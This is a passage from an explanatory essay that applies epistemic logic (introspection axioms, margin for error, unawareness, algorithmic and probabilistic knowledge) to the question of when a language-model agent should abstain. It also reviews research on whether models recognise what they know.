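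If someone asks Magoo whether the tree is 664 inches tall, the answering and abstention rules therefore conflict. He should say "no" if the tree is 666 inches tall and abstain if it is 665. An agent that estimates a value from a picture of a chart could face the same problem. Its developer could tell it to answer only when its estimate is far from the value it was asked about. That protects against false assertions, but the agent would sometimes abstain when it knows the answer.

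#### Replies in defence of axiom 4

Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that Williamson's contradiction depends on conflating different kinds of knowledge. What Magoo learns by looking is subject to a margin of error, but what he works out by reflection need not be. If Vp means "Magoo knows p by looking", the premise restricted to such knowledge is K(V¬hᵢ → ¬hᵢ₊₁). Magoo sees that the tree is not 0 inches tall and knows that he sees it, so he can infer that it is not 1 inch tall. But he has inferred this rather than seen it, so the restricted premise does not apply, and he cannot use this result to infer that the tree is not 2 inches tall. He can also know that he knows each of these things, so axiom 4 is safe. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) similarly argues that the key premise is ambiguous and, once properly stated, does not support the argument.

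Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, shows that Williamson's case for the margin-for-error principle fails when the quantity in question is the same in all the similar cases. If the tree could not easily have had a different height, Magoo's belief that it is not 664 inches tall could not easily have been false because the tree was a different height, however poor his eyesight.

Defining knowledge by local states gives another way to answer the argument. Suppose Magoo's local state contains a visual impression of the tree's height, which for simplicity is a whole number of inches within one inch of the true height. If the tree is 665 inches tall but looks 666, then for all he knows it could be anything from 665 to 667, so he knows that it is not 664. By the premise, if he knows that it is not 664, then it is not 665, which is false here. Having the same impression is an equivalence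 relation, so both introspection axioms hold.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes an argument by Williamson that also bears on this reply, because it concerns inner states. A person feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, without noticing any change from one millisecond to the next. Williamson holds that one knows something only if one's belief could not easily have been false. So if the person knows at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they know it. Then, one millisecond at a time, it follows that they still feel cold at noon, when in fact they feel hot. So they must at some moment feel cold without being in a position to know it. Since people can also gain or lose knowledge gradually, Williamson applies the same argument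 to knowledge itself, and so to axiom 4.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh reply with a counterexample to the requirement that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Someone drinks pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have secretly poisoned the glass. The drinker's belief that the water is pure could therefore easily have been false, but the drinker still seems to know that it is pure.

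Two local states of a computer program are the same if their stored numbers match, and different otherwise, so the argument about feeling cold does not undermine the proof that S5 holds for local states. The argument does give a reason to doubt that a model will respond correctly to every small difference between its own states, and only tests can settle whether it does.

### Unawareness

An agent that has never thought of p does not know p, and it does not know that it does not know p, because knowing that would require having thought of p. Axiom 5 rules out this combination. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations may forbid the driveway he has planned. He does not know that they forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know.

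Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, count an agent as aware of p if it knows p or knows that it does not know p (Kp ∨ K¬Kp). This formula is equivalent to axiom 5, so an S5 agent is aware of everything. They had proved in 1994 that S4, which lacks axiom 5, becomes S5, and so also rules out unawareness, if one adds the condition that an agent is aware of p if and only if it is aware of ¬p.

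One can prove this as follows. Suppose the agent is unaware of p, and let q be "the agent is unaware of p".

- Wherever q is true, the agent cannot rule out a situation in which it knows p, and in that situation q is false. So the agent never knows q. Since this is true in every situation, the agent knows it, and is therefore aware of q.
- By the added assumption, the agent is also aware of ¬q: it either knows ¬q or knows that it does not know ¬q. It does not know ¬q, because q is true.
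- But in the situation where it knows p, axiom 4 implies that it knows that it knows p, and hence that it knows ¬q. The agent cannot rule out that situation, so it does not know that it does not know ¬q. This is a contradiction.

Dekel and colleagues do not regard the assumption about p and ¬p as essential to unawareness, and they prove a more general result without it. They do not define unawareness in terms of knowledge. They write U for it and require only three things:

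| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent unaware of p neither knows p nor knows that it does not know p | Up → (¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp) |
| KU introspection | An agent never knows that it is unaware of p | ¬KUp |
| AU introspection | An agent unaware of p is also unaware of being unaware of p | Up → UUp |

Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a particular proposition, but it may well know that there are things it has not thought of.

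Suppose Up. AU introspection gives UUp, and applying plausibility to Up then gives ¬K¬KUp. By KU introspection, ¬KUp is true in every situation. In any model that defines knowledge by an accessibility relation, the agent knows whatever is true in every situation, a property called necessitation. So K¬KUp holds, which contradicts ¬K¬KUp, and the agent is therefore not unaware of anything.

The proof uses neither axiom 4 nor axiom 5, so no choice of accessibility relation avoids the result. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's colleague Watson. The dog would have barked at a human intruder, and the cat would have howled at a dog. Watson hears nothing but fails to conclude that there was no intruder, so he still considers a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder possible. If he had heard a bark or a howl, he would have known which intruder had come. His accessibility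 relation is therefore reflexive and transitive, as in S4, but not Euclidean. On the silent night, Watson neither knows that a human broke in nor knows that he does not know it, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But in this model he is aware of being unaware of it, which violates AU introspection.

Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to the situations in a standard model, which serve as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. An agent that has never thought of p should have less complete descriptions, in which p is neither true nor false. Modica and Rustichini build a logic on this idea. Their agent reasons as well as an S5 agent, but only about propositions it is aware of. An agent that knows p would ordinarily also know "p or q", but in their logic it draws this conclusion only if it is aware of q. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier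 and Schipper, 2004) extends the approach to several agents that reason about one another.

Two papers dispute the impossibility result. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent at least two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects that an agent with real unawareness violates necessitation, so a proof that assumes necessitation cannot count against the standard model. He proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. Neither response restores unrestricted negative introspection, because plausibility by itself contradicts axiom 5 wherever an agent is unaware of something.

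Unawareness of p itself is a minor problem for the abstention rule, because the rule applies only after a customer has asked whether p, and by then the question is part of the agent's local state. Dekel and colleagues make a similar point about a doctor who practised long before anyone had foreseen AIDS. She was unaware of the disease, but if asked what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

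The agent can be confidently wrong because of a possibility that the question does not mention. Suppose the service has replied "succeeded" and the agent has never considered that the customer's bank might send the money back. The refund has gone through in every situation the agent considers, so it answers "yes". If the bank has returned the money, this is a confident error, and the instruction to abstain when it does not know gives the agent no reason to hesitate. Modica and Rustichini's logic does not cover this case because it keeps axiom T, which excludes false belief. The developer has to supply the missing possibility, for example by listing in the agent's instructions the payment methods for which "succeeded" is not final.

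### Hintikka's position and the weaker logics

Hintikka accepted axiom 4 and rejected axiom 5 in *Knowledge and Belief*, before most of these arguments existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his defence of axiom 4 from a 1970 clarification. The defence uses a strong sense of "know" that requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for p is conclusive if no further inquiry could give the agent a reason to stop believing p. If the evidence left open that the agent did not know p, further inquiry might reveal that it did not, which would be a reason to stop believing p. So conclusive evidence has to rule out this possibility, and an agent that has such evidence can know that it knows p.

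Hintikka did not claim that people ordinarily use "know" in this strong sense, and he thought it had drawbacks. Few beliefs meet such a high standard, and conclusive evidence makes further inquiry pointless. The standard is more realistic for a refund, since a status that the payment service guarantees to be final comes close to meeting it.

His argument against axiom 5 was that the accessibility relation is not symmetric. A situation in which the agent has learned more is compatible with what it knows now, but once it has learned more, its present situation is no longer compatible with what it knows. The agent may therefore be unable to rule out that it already knows p, as in the variant of the refund example that satisfied S4 but not S5. The argument does not apply to facts that the agent can check against a complete record of its own inputs. If the refund agent's local state includes every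 reply from the service, the agent can see that "succeeded" is not among them and rule out any situation in which it has received that reply. A model has no comparable record of what it learned in training.

S4, the standard logic closest to Hintikka's view, permits confident error but not Magoo's tree, because it contains axiom 4. The model of Magoo's eyesight allows the tree, but its symmetric relation rules out confident error. Symmetry corresponds to the axiom p → K¬K¬p. Applied to the false belief about Sydney, this axiom gives K¬Kp directly, and the rest of the derivation then excludes the belief without axiom 5. A logic that permits both cases therefore has to give up symmetry as well as axiom 4. The obvious candidate is KT, which contains only the distribution principle and axiom T.

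The table shows which cases each logic permits, given the other assumptions of the relevant argument. Anyone who rejects the margin-for-error premise can change every "no" in the third column to "yes".

| Logic of knowledge | Confident error? | Limited discrimination? | Unawareness? | What remains of the abstention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5, where knowledge implies belief only for non-modal statements | Yes | No | No | The local state always shows when to abstain, but the agent may believe that it knows and answer anyway |
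| S4.2 with Stalnaker's account of belief | Yes | No | No | The agent can tell that it should abstain when it believes neither answer, but not when it believes one without knowing it |
| S4 | Yes | No | No | An agent that knows the answer knows that it knows, but one that does not may be unable to tell |
| KT | Yes | Yes | No | The agent may be unable to tell whether it should answer or abstain, so it needs a safety margin |
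| Modica and Rustichini's logic | No | No | Yes | The rule works as in S5 for propositions of which the agent is aware, and does not reach the others |

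## Choosing what "know" means for a language model

The meaning of "know" determines which replies comply with the abstention rule, and whether the introspection axioms are true by definition or need testing. Two questions help compare four possible meanings. The first is whether the refund has gone through, when the agent has seen only "accepted". The second is what the capital of Australia is, which the model has to answer from its training.

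### Information in the local state

Under the definition used so far, an agent knows p if p is true in every situation where the agent has the same local state. Both introspection axioms follow from this definition, so no experiment could refute them. The developer still has to say what the local state includes.

Suppose the agent's local state includes only the visible context (the instructions, the conversation and the tool results). Checking what the agent knows then requires that text and a list of the ways the bank and the payment service can behave. The refund agent knows that the service has accepted the request but not that the refund has gone through. Facts learned in training, such as the capital of Australia, are harder to deal with. If Canberra is the capital in every run of the system, every agent trivially knows it. If the system also contains runs in which Australia chose Sydney,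 the customer's question doesn't rule them out, so no model knows the answer, however reliably it answers "Canberra". Either way, the definition does not separate models that have learned the fact from models that have not.

The local state could also include the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Including them makes a difference only if the system contains runs in which the world was different before training. In a run where Sydney was the capital, different training texts would have produced different weights. If no such run ends with the actual weights, the model knows that Canberra is the capital. It knows this even if it answers "Sydney", because the definition requires only that the weights would have been different, not that the model can use the difference. Checking for such knowledge would require finding out what weights training would have produced if the fact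 had been different, which is hardly feasible for a large model.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. They add no information to the weights and the context, which already determine them as long as the computation gives the same result each time. The weights also don't affect whether the agent knows the refund's outcome, because training ended before the customer requested the refund.

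The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirements of this definition very stringent, since the agent's information has to rule out every possibility of error. But the agent doesn't have to do any reasoning. It knows every tautology and every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) gives the example of Alice, whose local state contains a number. Alice knows whether the number is prime, because the number itself determines the answer, although she may need a long computation to find out. By the same definition, a language model with a 300-digit number in its context knows whether that number is prime.

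### What the agent can work out

Logicians call this kind of knowledge implicit and contrast it with explicit knowledge, which the agent can actually use. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, sets out the version for knowledge. For each situation, the modeller lists the formulas of which the agent is aware. If Ap means that p is on the list, and Xp means that the agent explicitly knows p, then:

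Xp ↔ Kp ∧ Ap.

The list can contain any formulas. An agent may be aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p", which Schipper suggests could represent people who look only at the first few results of a web search. Because the list is unrestricted, neither introspection axiom is guaranteed to hold. An agent violates axiom 4 if it explicitly knows p but is not aware of the formula Xp, and it violates axiom 5 if it does not explicitly know p and is not aware of the formula ¬Xp.

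If the accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, two restrictions on awareness restore axiom 4 for X, and axiom 5 for every p of which the agent is aware. The agent must be aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every basic proposition in it, and it must be aware of the same formulas in all situations that it cannot tell apart. To see why axiom 5 holds, suppose the agent is aware of p but does not explicitly know it. Then it does not implicitly know p either, and this is true in every situation it cannot rule out. It therefore implicitly knows ¬Xp, and since it is aware of that formula, it explicitly knows it.

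A customer's question makes the agent aware of p, so the abstention rule needs only this restricted form of axiom 5. However, the agent still reasons perfectly about everything it is aware of. If someone asks whether the 300-digit number is prime, the agent explicitly knows the answer.

#### Knowledge as the output of a procedure

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, address this by splitting the local state into an algorithm A and the remaining data ℓ. Given a formula and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes" if it finds that the agent knows the formula, "No" if it finds that the agent does not know it, and "?" if it cannot tell. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of p, now written Xp, under this condition:

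Xp if and only if A(p, ℓ) = "Yes".

Halpern and colleagues put the algorithm A in the local state because an agent that could run several algorithms would not necessarily know which to trust. For example, if one algorithm always returns "Yes" and another always returns "No", one of them must be right about p, but an agent does not know which just because it can run both. For a language model, A could be the weights and the software that runs them, and ℓ the context.

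The algorithm can be wrong, so algorithmic knowledge is a form of belief. An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when Kp is true and "No" only when Kp is false. It is complete if it never returns "?". If it is both sound and complete, Xp is equivalent to Kp and the S5 axioms hold. Soundness alone is not very useful, because an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound.

Whether the introspection axioms hold depends on what the algorithm returns when queried about its own results. As before, p is "the refund has gone through".

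| Query about p | Query about the agent's own knowledge | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|
| p: "Yes", so Xp is true | Xp: "No", so XXp is false | 4 |
| p: "?", so Xp is false | ¬Xp: "?", so X¬Xp is false | 5 |

An unreliable procedure can fail in both ways. An algorithm that always returns "?" makes no mistakes, so it is sound, but it still violates axiom 5. Halpern and Pucella prove in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that without restrictions on the algorithm, algorithmic knowledge obeys no laws beyond those of propositional logic. Whether the introspection axioms hold for a particular procedure is therefore an empirical question.

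A weaker kind of introspection still holds. Halpern and colleagues show that Xp → KXp and ¬Xp → K¬Xp are always true, because the agent's local state contains both the algorithm and its data. That state determines what the algorithm will return, even if the agent has no means of extracting this information.

This is no longer true if the procedure involves chance, as it does when software samples a model's replies. Halpern and Pucella represent a randomised algorithm as a deterministic one that receives a sequence of coin tosses as an extra input, and they assume that the agent does not know the tosses. Under this assumption, the local state of a model that would say "Yes" in 70 per cent of draws determines only that probability, so the model does not know, even implicitly, whether it will say "Yes" this time.

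A "Yes" from an unsound procedure is still evidence. In an example from the same paper, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. His procedure is to toss it once and return "Yes, double-headed" if it lands heads. A double-headed coin always produces "Yes" and a fair one does so half the time, so "Yes" favours the double-headed coin by two to one. But if only one coin in 100 were double-headed, the probability that Bob's was double-headed after a "Yes" would be only about 2 per cent. Similarly, if a model rarely gets a kind of question right, its "yes, I know" does not make a correct answer likely, unless it hardly ever gives that reply when it is wrong.

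A refund agent that takes "accepted" to mean "completed" has algorithmic knowledge of p in both w₁ and w₂, although p is false in w₂. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia has algorithmic knowledge of a falsehood. A checker can observe algorithmic knowledge directly by running the agent with its real instructions and asking it whether p is true and whether it knows p. To find out whether the procedure is sound, the checker also has to establish Kp independently. The checker can do this for the refund by using the payment service's documentation, but for facts learned in training, the checker usually has only a list of correct answers.

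### Stable correct answers

Most research on what language models know relies on such lists. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Defining Knowledge* that this research mostly follows a 2019 protocol, in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". One correct completion is enough, even if the model would answer "Hamburg" to a paraphrase. They also found inconsistent uses of "knowledge". Some studies that edit facts in a model use a single wording to decide what the model knew beforehand, but use paraphrases to judge whether the edit worked. Another study uses "beliefs" and "internal knowledge" interchangeably.

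Fierro and colleagues compared this practice with five philosophical definitions and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

| Definition | What it requires of a model that knows p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model is confident of p and everything p implies, and of nothing that contradicts p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
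| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model is confident of p and has a rationale for it | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | The model believes p, and this leads to correct answers on relevant related matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

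The survey included about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The most popular definition, intellectual virtue, is one of the hardest to test because it concerns why the model gives an answer. Fierro and colleagues call this an open problem. Eleven per cent of the philosophers and 34 per cent of the computer scientists said yes when asked whether language models currently know anything.

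The choice of definition can change the verdict on the same set of answers. When the researchers questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, it answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge is true belief with full consistency. It did know this if knowledge is justified true belief, because it gave a correct explanation when asked to reason step by step. It also knew this by the standard of predictive success, which tolerates the claim that mammals do not lay eggs because that claim is nearly always right. The researchers put only a handful of questions to one model, so the example does not measure how often the definitions lead to different verdicts.

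A requirement needs a definition of "know" that a tester can apply to thousands of questions. One option, the closest to predictive success, is that a model knows p, written Sp, if it answers correctly across a fixed set of paraphrases, repeated draws and closely related questions. Axiom T holds by definition because the answers must be correct. Axioms 4 and 5 are empirical claims, since the definition guarantees neither. Under axiom 4, a model that reliably answers a question correctly also reliably says that it knows the answer. Under axiom 5, a model that does not reliably answer correctly reliably says that it does not know.

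This definition works for the capital of Australia. A model knows the answer if it says "Canberra" however the question is worded, but not if it sometimes says "Sydney". Checking this requires the model's answers, a list of correct answers, and a decision about which paraphrases and related questions to include.

Defining knowledge as consistently correct answers does not work for the refund. Suppose the agent always answers "yes" after "accepted", however the customer words the question. It is consistently correct in w₁, so it knows p there, and consistently wrong in w₂, so it does not know p there. But its local state is the same in both, and an agent can follow the rules only if its local state determines whether it knows p in the rules' sense. The problem does not arise for the capital, because the correct answer is the same in every relevant run. It does arise for facts that may have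 changed since training, such as who holds an office. A consistent answer may then be right one month and wrong the next, even though nothing in the model or the question has changed.

### Probability of being correct

The remaining option is to say that the agent knows p if the probability of p, given its local state, is at least some threshold θ. Zamir and Moses call this probability the agent's degree of belief and write it as β(p). It is the fraction of runs where p is true, among all runs where the agent has that local state, with each run weighted by its probability. The agent need not calculate β(p) or be able to report it.

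Both introspection axioms hold by definition, because the local state determines β(p) and therefore whether β(p) reaches the threshold. Axiom T fails for any threshold below 1, since an agent may then know something false. The distribution principle fails too. If the threshold is 0.95 and two independent refunds each have a 96 per cent chance of having gone through, the agent knows that the first went through and knows that the second did. It doesn't know that both did, because the probability of both is about 92 per cent.

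Suppose that 98 per cent of accepted refunds have gone through by the time customers ask about them. With a threshold of 0.95, in both w₁ and w₂ the agent counts as knowing that the refund has gone through, and should say "yes". If knowing requires ruling out w₂, the agent should abstain. The shop has to decide whether misinforming two customers in 100 is acceptable.

#### The average over all assertions

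Zamir and Moses ask what an agent's degrees of belief must be if a condition has to hold with a certain probability whenever the agent acts. Let φ be the condition, α the action, and μ the probability of a set of runs. Their main theorem is:

μ(φ@α | α) = E(β(φ)@α | α).

The left side is the probability that φ is true when the agent performs α. The right side is the average of β(φ) over the occasions when it performs α. The theorem requires that, given the agent's local state, whether φ is true is independent of whether the agent performs α. This holds for facts about the past, such as the bank's decision. For the refund agent, the theorem means the expected share of correct "yes" replies equals the average probability, at the moment of each reply, that the refund has gone through.

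An agent can meet an accuracy requirement on average while giving some poorly supported answers. If it says "yes" to 80 customers when the probability of being right is 99 per cent and to 20 when it is 79 per cent, it will be right about 95 per cent of the time overall. Zamir and Moses prove that the share of occasions on which β reaches the required level can be arbitrarily small. In one version of their construction, the agent's degree of belief is just under 95 per cent on 99 occasions out of 100, but it is certain on the remaining occasion and so meets a requirement of 95 per cent.

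A very high success rate guarantees that the agent's degree of belief is high on most of the occasions when it acts. If the condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its degree of belief in the condition is at least 1 − ε. In this sense, the agent "probably approximately knows" the condition. A success rate of 99 per cent implies a degree of belief of at least 90 per cent on at least 90 per cent of occasions. For a success rate of 95 per cent, both figures fall to about 78 per cent.

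The theorem also shows what an agent gains by holding back when its degree of belief is low. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob should fire together, but each message between them has a 10 per cent chance of being lost. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he fires if he receives at least one, which happens 99 per cent of the time. He also replies to tell her whether he will fire. If Alice always fires, she succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but she sometimes fires after Bob has told her that he won't. If she holds back after a "No", she succeeds 99.899 per cent of the times she fires.

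The theorem is a form of the law of total probability, so it is true of careless agents as well as careful ones. It does not concern the confidence that a model states or that software computes from its outputs. If we replace β with the model's stated confidence, the equation becomes an empirical claim, and it is false of any agent that is overconfident on average.

To estimate β for refunds, a checker needs records of how many similar refunds went through. Zamir and Moses assume that every event has a fixed probability, which may be reasonable for closed bank accounts but not for a fraudster who picks cases to deceive the agent. For the capital of Australia, β is not informative by itself, because if Canberra is the capital in every run, its probability is 1 for every model. The checker has to group the question with others, such as those on which the model computes a similar confidence,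 and count how many the model answers correctly. The result depends on the grouping, since a model that is right about 95 per cent of capitals may do better on famous ones and much worse on obscure ones.

### A rule for choosing

| Meaning of "know" | True by definition | Has to be tested | What a checker needs | Refund, after "accepted" | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p follows from the local state | T, 4 and 5 | Whether the agent uses the information | The agent's exact context and the ways others may behave | Does not know | Trivial or impossible with the context alone; with the weights, may know even if it answers "Sydney" |
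| The agent's procedure returns "Yes" | Neither T, 4 nor 5 | T, 4 and 5 | The agent's answers about p and about its own knowledge | Knows if it says "yes", even in w₂ | Knows whatever it affirms |
| Stable correct answers | T | 4 and 5 | Correct answers, many wordings and repeated draws | If it always says "yes", knows in w₁ but not in w₂ | Knows if it says "Canberra" every time |
| Probability of at least θ | 4 and 5 | Whether the model's confidence matches the probability | Outcomes of many similar cases | Knows if enough such refunds go through | Depends on its accuracy on similar questions |

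A developer can choose a definition of "know" by asking whether anyone can list the situations that fit what the agent has seen. This is usually possible for tool results and customer records, and the requirement should then define knowledge by the visible context. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* describes implicit knowledge as useful for specifications, and algorithmic knowledge as useful for describing what agents can compute and use. The context therefore determines the correct reply, and the tester runs the agent to see whether its procedure produces that reply.

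For facts learned in training, no such list exists. If the facts do not change, the tester can record which ones the model consistently answers correctly, count those as known, and compare the model's abstentions with that record. If the developer can accept a stated error rate and has outcomes from similar cases, a probability threshold works better, because the agent can use it to decide when to answer, instead of the tester only sorting the answers afterwards.

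The refund agent needs more than one definition of "know", since it reads the status from a tool but may have learned in training what the status means. The shop can avoid mixing definitions by writing in the agent's instructions that "accepted" is not final, so that the visible context is enough to answer the whole question.

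## Testing whether a model recognises what it knows and what it does not

To test the introspection axioms on facts learned in training, a tester must measure both whether the model has the answer to a question and whether it recognises that it has or lacks it. One reply rarely establishes both. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Australia may lack the answer, or may have it but not recognise that it does.

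### The two-by-two test

In the first stage, the tester requires the model to answer every question, with no option to abstain, and repeats each question in several wordings and draws. If knowledge means stable correct answers, the model knows the answers it gets right throughout. In the second stage, the tester asks in fresh conversations whether the model knows the answer, so that its earlier replies are not part of the context. Suppose 100 questions give these results:

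| | Says that it knows | Says that it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently answers correctly (60) | 54: recognised knowledge | 6: failure of axiom 4 |
| Does not (40) | 18: failure of axiom 5 | 22: recognised ignorance |

Axiom 4 fails for 6 of the 60 answers that the model knows, or 10 per cent. Axiom 5 fails for 18 of the 40 that it does not know, or 45 per cent. The axioms are universal claims, so one confirmed failure of either axiom refutes it for this model. The failure rates matter more to someone who relies on the abstention rule. That person needs both rates, because a model that always claims to know never violates axiom 4 but violates axiom 5 on every question it cannot answer, and a model that always denies knowing does the reverse.

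Each question needs a single answer that is hard to guess. If asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, even if it does not know what a composite number is. The tester also has to record what the model says about its knowledge separately from whether it abstains. A model that gives a wrong answer and adds that it is guessing has recognised its ignorance, even though it has broken the abstention rule.

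Questions with a defect, such as a false premise or missing information, cannot be answered as they stand, so they leave the top row of the table empty and cannot reveal a failure of axiom 4. They are also weak evidence about axiom 5, because careful reading is often enough to spot the defect.

### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran both stages on models with up to 52 billion weights, built by the AI company Anthropic. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the paper's measures.

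P(True) is the model's probability that a given answer is correct. To measure it, the researchers let the model answer a question, showed it the answer as a proposal, asked whether the proposal was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to (A).

P(IK) is the probability a model gives, before answering a question, that it knows the answer. The researchers added an extra output to the model for this estimate and trained the whole model to predict its own success. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each training question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

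Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) concerns the world, specifically whether an answer is correct, whereas P(IK) concerns the model. P(IK) therefore tests the introspection axioms more directly. Because the researchers trained the model to produce P(IK), a good result shows that a model can learn to recognise what it knows, but not whether it would do so without training.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 per cent. It improved when the researchers included examples of other questions with judged answers. On tasks with short answers, it improved further when they showed the model five of its own attempts at the question. Answers with a P(True) above 50 per cent were then much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. Models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more accurately than their own,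 perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

The researchers reported how well P(IK) separated questions that the largest model usually got right from those it did not. The figures below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen question of the first kind received a higher score than a randomly chosen question of the second kind. Random scores would give 0.5.

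| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every task except word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only on trivia could thus tell to some extent which problems of other kinds it could solve, but its scores on those problems were badly calibrated and mostly too low. Its scores on the story passages were all low. If a developer had set that model to abstain whenever P(IK) was below 50 per cent, it would have declined many passages that it could complete, which is the pattern of a failure of axiom 4. Training on all four other tasks helped with word problems, but the model then became overconfident about them.

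P(IK) also depended on the context, rising when the researchers supplied a document relevant to a trivia question or a useful hint for a word problem. A refund agent needs the same sensitivity to context, because a new tool result should change what it believes it knows.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures more than how hard a question is, which an outsider could judge just as well. They compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different texts. Each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer itself than which the other could answer. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

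In another experiment, which anticipated later work on abstention, the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Including twenty worked examples in the prompt did not fix this.

### Answers a model holds but does not give

The first stage of the test assumes that a model's answers show what it knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) question this by measuring knowledge without relying on any single answer. They score every correct answer to a question and every plausible wrong one, then calculate the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scores based on the model's observable output probabilities measure its external knowledge, and scores based on its activations measure its internal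 knowledge. Knowledge is hidden to the extent that the internal measure exceeds every external one.

Their example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model, produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
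| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The last column gives the score from a linear classifier, a simple program that the researchers trained on other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. The classifier ranks the two correct answers highest, although the model would usually answer "BMW".

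Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal measure was higher than the best external measure for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9 per cent, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it.

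The researchers describe these as answers that the model knows perfectly but fails to generate. That seems too strong for the Volvo example. The classifier ranked both answers first, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability below 50 per cent and "Volvo" only 8 per cent. An agent that answered only when this score exceeded 50 per cent would have abstained.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked at the moment when a model begins its answer. A model computes its output in a series of layers, and they tried to read the first piece of the correct answer from the middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher than every decoy, using up to eight answers to other questions of the same type as decoys. They then checked whether the model's final output ranked the same piece first.

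Ruscio and Thompson examined eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using questions on which the final output favoured something other than the correct piece. One reading method found the correct piece in 23 to 42 per cent of these failures, a second in 33 to 43 per cent, and a third in 27 to 31 per cent. A control trained on random labels found it in 10 to 15 per cent, close to chance with eight decoys. The methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent. Ruscio and Thompson therefore say that readability depends on the reading method and should not be taken for belief. Their figures replace those in an earlier version, which were distorted by an extraction error.

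The researchers also strengthened the signal for the correct piece to the level typical of the model's successes. The model then began with the right piece in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, but finished with a correct answer in only 31 to 38 per cent. A readable first piece therefore often does not lead to a complete answer. The method cannot be used to correct a model in practice, because the researchers have to know the answer first. For some questions, changing only the formatting and the instruction turned a wrong answer into a correct one, which is a good reason to use several wordings in the first stage.

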